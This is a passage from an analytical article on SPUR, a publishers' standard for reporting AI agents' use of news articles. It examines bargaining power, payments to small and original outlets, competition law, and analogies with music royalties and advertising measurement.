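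Whether payment makes the market fairer depends largely on who receives it. The standard makes no distinction between a newspaper that spends months on an investigation and a website that rewrites it in ten minutes. Paying the newspaper also doesn't guarantee its reporters anything. EU law gives publishers a special right over online uses of their articles and entitles journalists to an appropriate share of the revenue from it. But a report in the preview format has to include the article's address and need not name its author, so a freelance journalist would depend on the newspaper for the usage figures as well as the money.

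### The case for shared measurement

Sweeting reports that Buttle said at the release that SPUR wants publishers to "negotiate with platforms from a position of strength". With comparable counts, a newspaper could see which offers paid least per grounded answer and turn them down. Buttle told Tobitt in June that publishers will probably lose money "as we have in search and social" if prices don't reflect the readers lost to AI answers.

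Springer argues in The Media Leader's *Telemetry* that AI companies would benefit too, because they would get licensed material of known origin and face less risk of a lawsuit. He also expects AI systems to give better answers, because he thinks they otherwise absorb whatever attracts the most engagement, which rewards sensational stories over accurate ones.

The legal benefit is real, but it comes from the licence rather than the reports. The claim about better answers is weaker. An AI company can already record which articles its agent loads, so sending those records to publishers wouldn't help it learn which sources are good. The five events also don't distinguish false stories from true ones. Answers could improve only indirectly, for example if the reports led to licences that paid for more journalism.

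### Missing data or weak bargaining power

A publisher with perfect data might still have to accept a low price. Let $v$ be what a newspaper's articles are worth to an AI company in a year, and $a$ what the company could get from its best alternative, such as a rival's coverage or a scraped copy, after allowing for the legal risk. The company should pay at most $v-a$. If the newspaper would accept no less than $c$ and wins a share $\beta$ of the gain from a deal, the price is

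$$p=c+\beta\,(v-a-c).$$

In an invented example, a newspaper's articles are worth £100,000 to the company, the company's alternative is worth £90,000, and the newspaper would accept £2,000. A deal then creates a gain of £8,000. If the newspaper wins a quarter of that gain, it gets £4,000 in total. Usage reports might help it win half, which would raise the price to £6,000. A court ruling that cut the value of the alternative to £50,000 would raise the price to £14,000, even if the newspaper still won a quarter of the gain. Usage data can therefore be worth having and still matter less than the company's alternatives.

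Almost the whole Danish news industry negotiates through one organisation, DPCMO. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google, which makes Gemini, don't dispute having trained on its members' work but won't pay for it. DPCMO sued OpenAI in February. The dispute is some evidence that publishers can know an AI company has used their articles and still not get paid. The evidence is imperfect because the case concerns training, and because DPCMO didn't have detailed counts, which might have strengthened its case.

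Buttle accepts much of this objection. Speaking for himself rather than SPUR, he told the Reuters Institute that the buyers were "a handful of players with endless resources". The US court ruling he is waiting for would help publishers by making unlicensed use riskier, not by giving them more data. Usage data would therefore help most where a publisher already has something that AI companies can't easily replace.

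### Large brands, local papers and specialists

Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. MediaPost's *The New Deal* similarly describes content deals with some large publishers but not with small or medium-sized ones.

Usage reports could help a small publisher by revealing unnoticed demand for its work. A specialist site might find that AI agents ground thousands of answers in its coverage of one industry. If few others cover that industry, the site could have a stronger case for payment per article than a national newspaper whose stories are widely covered elsewhere.

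The costs of using the data favour large publishers, though. A £20,000 audit would cost 2% of the income from a £1 million licence but four times the income from a £5,000 licence. Small publishers would probably gain only if somebody used the reports to pay many of them at once. ProRata, which makes an AI search tool for publishers' websites, already does something similar. It promises to share half of its revenue among the publishers whose work contributed to each answer, and its partners own almost 1,500 publications. This shows that small payments to many publishers are practical, but ProRata, unlike OpenAI, built its product around licensed content.

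### Members and non-members

Publishers can receive reports in SPUR's format without joining the coalition. Members can influence what the format measures, but their influence is unequal, because all the board members Owen lists are large organisations. OpenAttribution had promised one vote per member and a technical committee independent of its board.

The members that joined SPUR in October made the coalition more varied. They included Blog Preston, the French financial site Zone Bourse and the Independent Community News Network (ICNN), which has 120 small publishers. Granger writes that ICNN's membership of SPUR means those publishers are represented in discussions with AI companies.

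This is true only in a limited sense. The 120 publishers share one membership, and trade bodies don't sit on the board. SPUR doesn't negotiate licences, so it discusses rules with AI companies rather than prices. The Independent Media Association describes the benefit to its members more modestly, as a chance to contribute to the standards.

The October members also joined ten days after version 1.0 came out, so they can influence only what SPUR does next. Any of them could have commented on the draft, though, and several bodies representing small publishers had joined in June. The auditing rules are still undecided, and local papers have a particular interest in keeping audits cheap. Whether SPUR changes a rule at small members' request when a founding member objects would be a better test of representation than the number of small members.

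### The outlet that broke the story

Springer points out that other sites and AI platforms can reproduce a single BBC story thousands of times. Even accurate usage reports could therefore lead to payments going to sites that copied the story rather than to the BBC.

Suppose the local paper's investigation into the mayor's building contract cost £20,000, and 20 other sites rewrote the story. An AI agent answers 10,000 questions about the contract and grounds each answer in one of the 21 versions, chosen at random. At a penny per answer, the local paper would get about £4.76 and the other sites about £95.24 between them. If the local paper had blocked the agent and the others hadn't, the paper would get nothing.

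Copyright gives the newspaper limited protection because it covers an article's wording, not the facts. A licensing pool could pay a bonus to the first outlet to publish, but two newspapers may find the same facts independently, and a website can backdate a page. The pool could instead share the payment for a rewrite with the source it names, but this would give the rewriter a reason to leave the name out.

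News agencies may do better. Buttle told the Reuters Institute that AI systems would probably get straightforward reports of events from agencies under licence, and that other publishers should offer more analysis, opinion and recognisable people. This may be good commercial advice for a national newspaper, but it is less useful to a local paper that mainly reports on courts and councils that perhaps no agency covers.

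### Writing for whatever is counted

Marketing Dive describes growing pressure on publishers to optimise their work for AI answers. The advertising trade body IAB found more than 20 companies selling tools to measure visibility in those answers, with little consistency in their methods or results. A common format would give publishers better figures, but it would also show them more clearly what to optimise for.

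Errors in a platform's figures can mislead publishers about what to produce. In 2016 Facebook admitted that for two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. By then, many publishers had moved money and staff into video, partly because it seemed to be in demand on social media platforms. A similar mistake in an AI company's grounding figures could lead newspapers to cut reporting that readers valued.

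Editors can undervalue a story even when the figures on its AI use are correct. AI systems may draw on a story about a planning meeting for only three answers in a year, even if that story stops a corrupt deal. Page views already create this problem for newspapers, and reports on AI use would add another measure by which such stories look worthless.

### What rival publishers may agree on

Publishers compete for readers and licences, so competition law limits what they may decide together. Agreeing on the meaning of "grounded" is ordinary standard-setting. Agreeing to charge a penny for each grounded event would be price-fixing, and agreeing to block OpenAI until it paid could be an illegal boycott. Template contract terms fall in between. A common audit clause would probably carry little legal risk, but a common minimum fee would be very risky.

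Under EU guidelines, a technical standard is generally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the process is open, nobody has to comply and everyone can use the result on fair terms. SPUR's voluntary, open-source format meets most of these conditions. It is weaker on participation, because full membership is open only to organisations whose main activity is original journalism, and AI companies can hold only advisory seats. SPUR also emphasises that members keep "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships".

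The standard could make illegal coordination easier. Prices per grounded answer are easier to compare than lump-sum licences, so rivals could more easily notice and match each other's prices. The preview profile reduces this risk by letting each publisher see only its own events. Members would still have to avoid sharing their current and planned prices in SPUR's meetings.

Excluding rivals can also be illegal. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, now one of SPUR's founding members, over bylaws that helped its member newspapers keep local competitors from joining. SPUR would face a similar complaint if it persuaded AI companies to send reports only to its members.

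The law does allow some joint selling, as Denmark's shared negotiator shows, but joint selling has its own risks. Spain's competition authority fined the country's main society of authors and publishers in June 2024 after finding that it had abused its dominant position, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

### Music royalties

Streaming services such as Spotify report plays to the owners of the music and divide much of their royalty money by share of plays, with mixed results. An AI licensing pool would do much the same with grounded events.

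- The money is concentrated. Britain's competition regulator found in 2022 that the top 0.4% of artists had over 60% of streams.
- Small amounts can disappear. Since 2024 Spotify has paid no recording royalties for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months.
- Reports don't help if nobody knows whom to pay. In 2021 streaming services handed over $424 million in royalties that they had not matched to songwriters and music publishers to the American body that collects for them.

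These problems could all arise in news, and the last one closely resembles the local paper's difficulty with rewrites. The music industry handles that problem better. Copyright protects the song as well as the recording, so the songwriter gets paid when a band records a cover, whereas a newspaper that rewrites an investigation usually owes the original reporter nothing.

Listeners also ask for a particular song, so a streaming service needs to have it, but someone asking why the mayor resigned seldom cares which newspaper supplied the answer. The file-sharing service Napster shut down after copyright lawsuits, and licensed services grew afterwards. That order matters because record companies could already refuse to license their music before usage reports were used to divide the proceeds. Most news publishers still lack that power.

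### Measurement in online advertising

The advertising market, which Buttle takes as a model for AI licensing, shows that better measurement can reduce waste. In 2020 ISBA, the British advertisers' trade body, and the accountants PwC traced advertisers' money through the automated market. Publishers received 51%, and the researchers couldn't account for 15%. In a repeat study in 2023, publishers received 65% and the unexplained share had fallen to 3%. Both studies covered large advertisers and well-known publishers that chose to take part, and the samples differed between the two, so better measurement may not explain the whole improvement.

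Springer's example is ads.txt, a file introduced in 2017 in which a website lists the companies allowed to sell its advertising space. Ads.txt made one common fraud, selling space under another site's name, much harder. But it spread quickly partly because Google's buying tool stopped buying from unlisted sellers, and SPUR has no buyer of that size enforcing its standard. Ads.txt files are also public, so any buyer can check them, while much of what an AI company reports would remain impossible to check from outside.

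Advertisers had a strong reason to demand measurement because they were paying for ads that nobody saw. In AI licensing, sellers want the measurement, but buyers may prefer to do without it.

Counting impressions also didn't give publishers control of the market. In April 2025 a US court found that Google had illegally monopolised two of the markets through which publishers sell advertising. The privacy campaign group noyb (2024) estimated that publishers earn a couple of cents per consenting user from online tracking, while the profits go to advertising networks and large technology companies. Noyb was arguing against tracking, so its figure can't replace a market study. But the Forum on Information and Democracy shares its concern about power, and was still calling for structural reform of online advertising after October 2025. Digiday similarly worries that measurement standards in the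 new market for advertising in AI products may simply transfer power from one generation of dominant platforms to the next.

### What to look for by October 2027

The number of SPUR members and the number of reports sent would be poor measures of success, because both could grow while most publishers remained unpaid. The table lists more useful evidence to look for a year after the release.

| Question | Good evidence | Evidence that could mislead |
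|---|---|---|
| Do publishers know more? | A leading AI agent reports grounding, even to publishers it doesn't pay | AI companies join SPUR's advisory board |
| Can anyone trust the reports? | An independent auditor publishes the share of events that a company left out | The company signs its reports |
| Can publishers refuse? | Test answers stop using a publisher's exclusives after it refuses | Fewer visits from the company's named bots |
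| Do smaller publishers benefit? | Local and specialist titles get licences, at prices per grounded answer close to those of large brands | The total value of all deals rises |
| Does the money follow the reporting? | The outlet that broke a story receives most of the payments for it | Citations of news articles rise |

Checking the last row would require some research. An observer could choose 100 exclusives, find out who published each one first, and ask the publishers or the licensing pool what share of the payments went to that outlet. If the original outlets received 10% of the money and their imitators 90%, the market would be transparent but not fair in the sense that matters most to reporters.

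Prices might also rise for reasons unrelated to the standard, such as a court ruling. To check for this, the observer could compare renewals with AI companies that had started reporting to renewals with companies that had not, using publishers of similar size in the same country. If prices rose equally in both groups, the reports probably contributed little to the increase.
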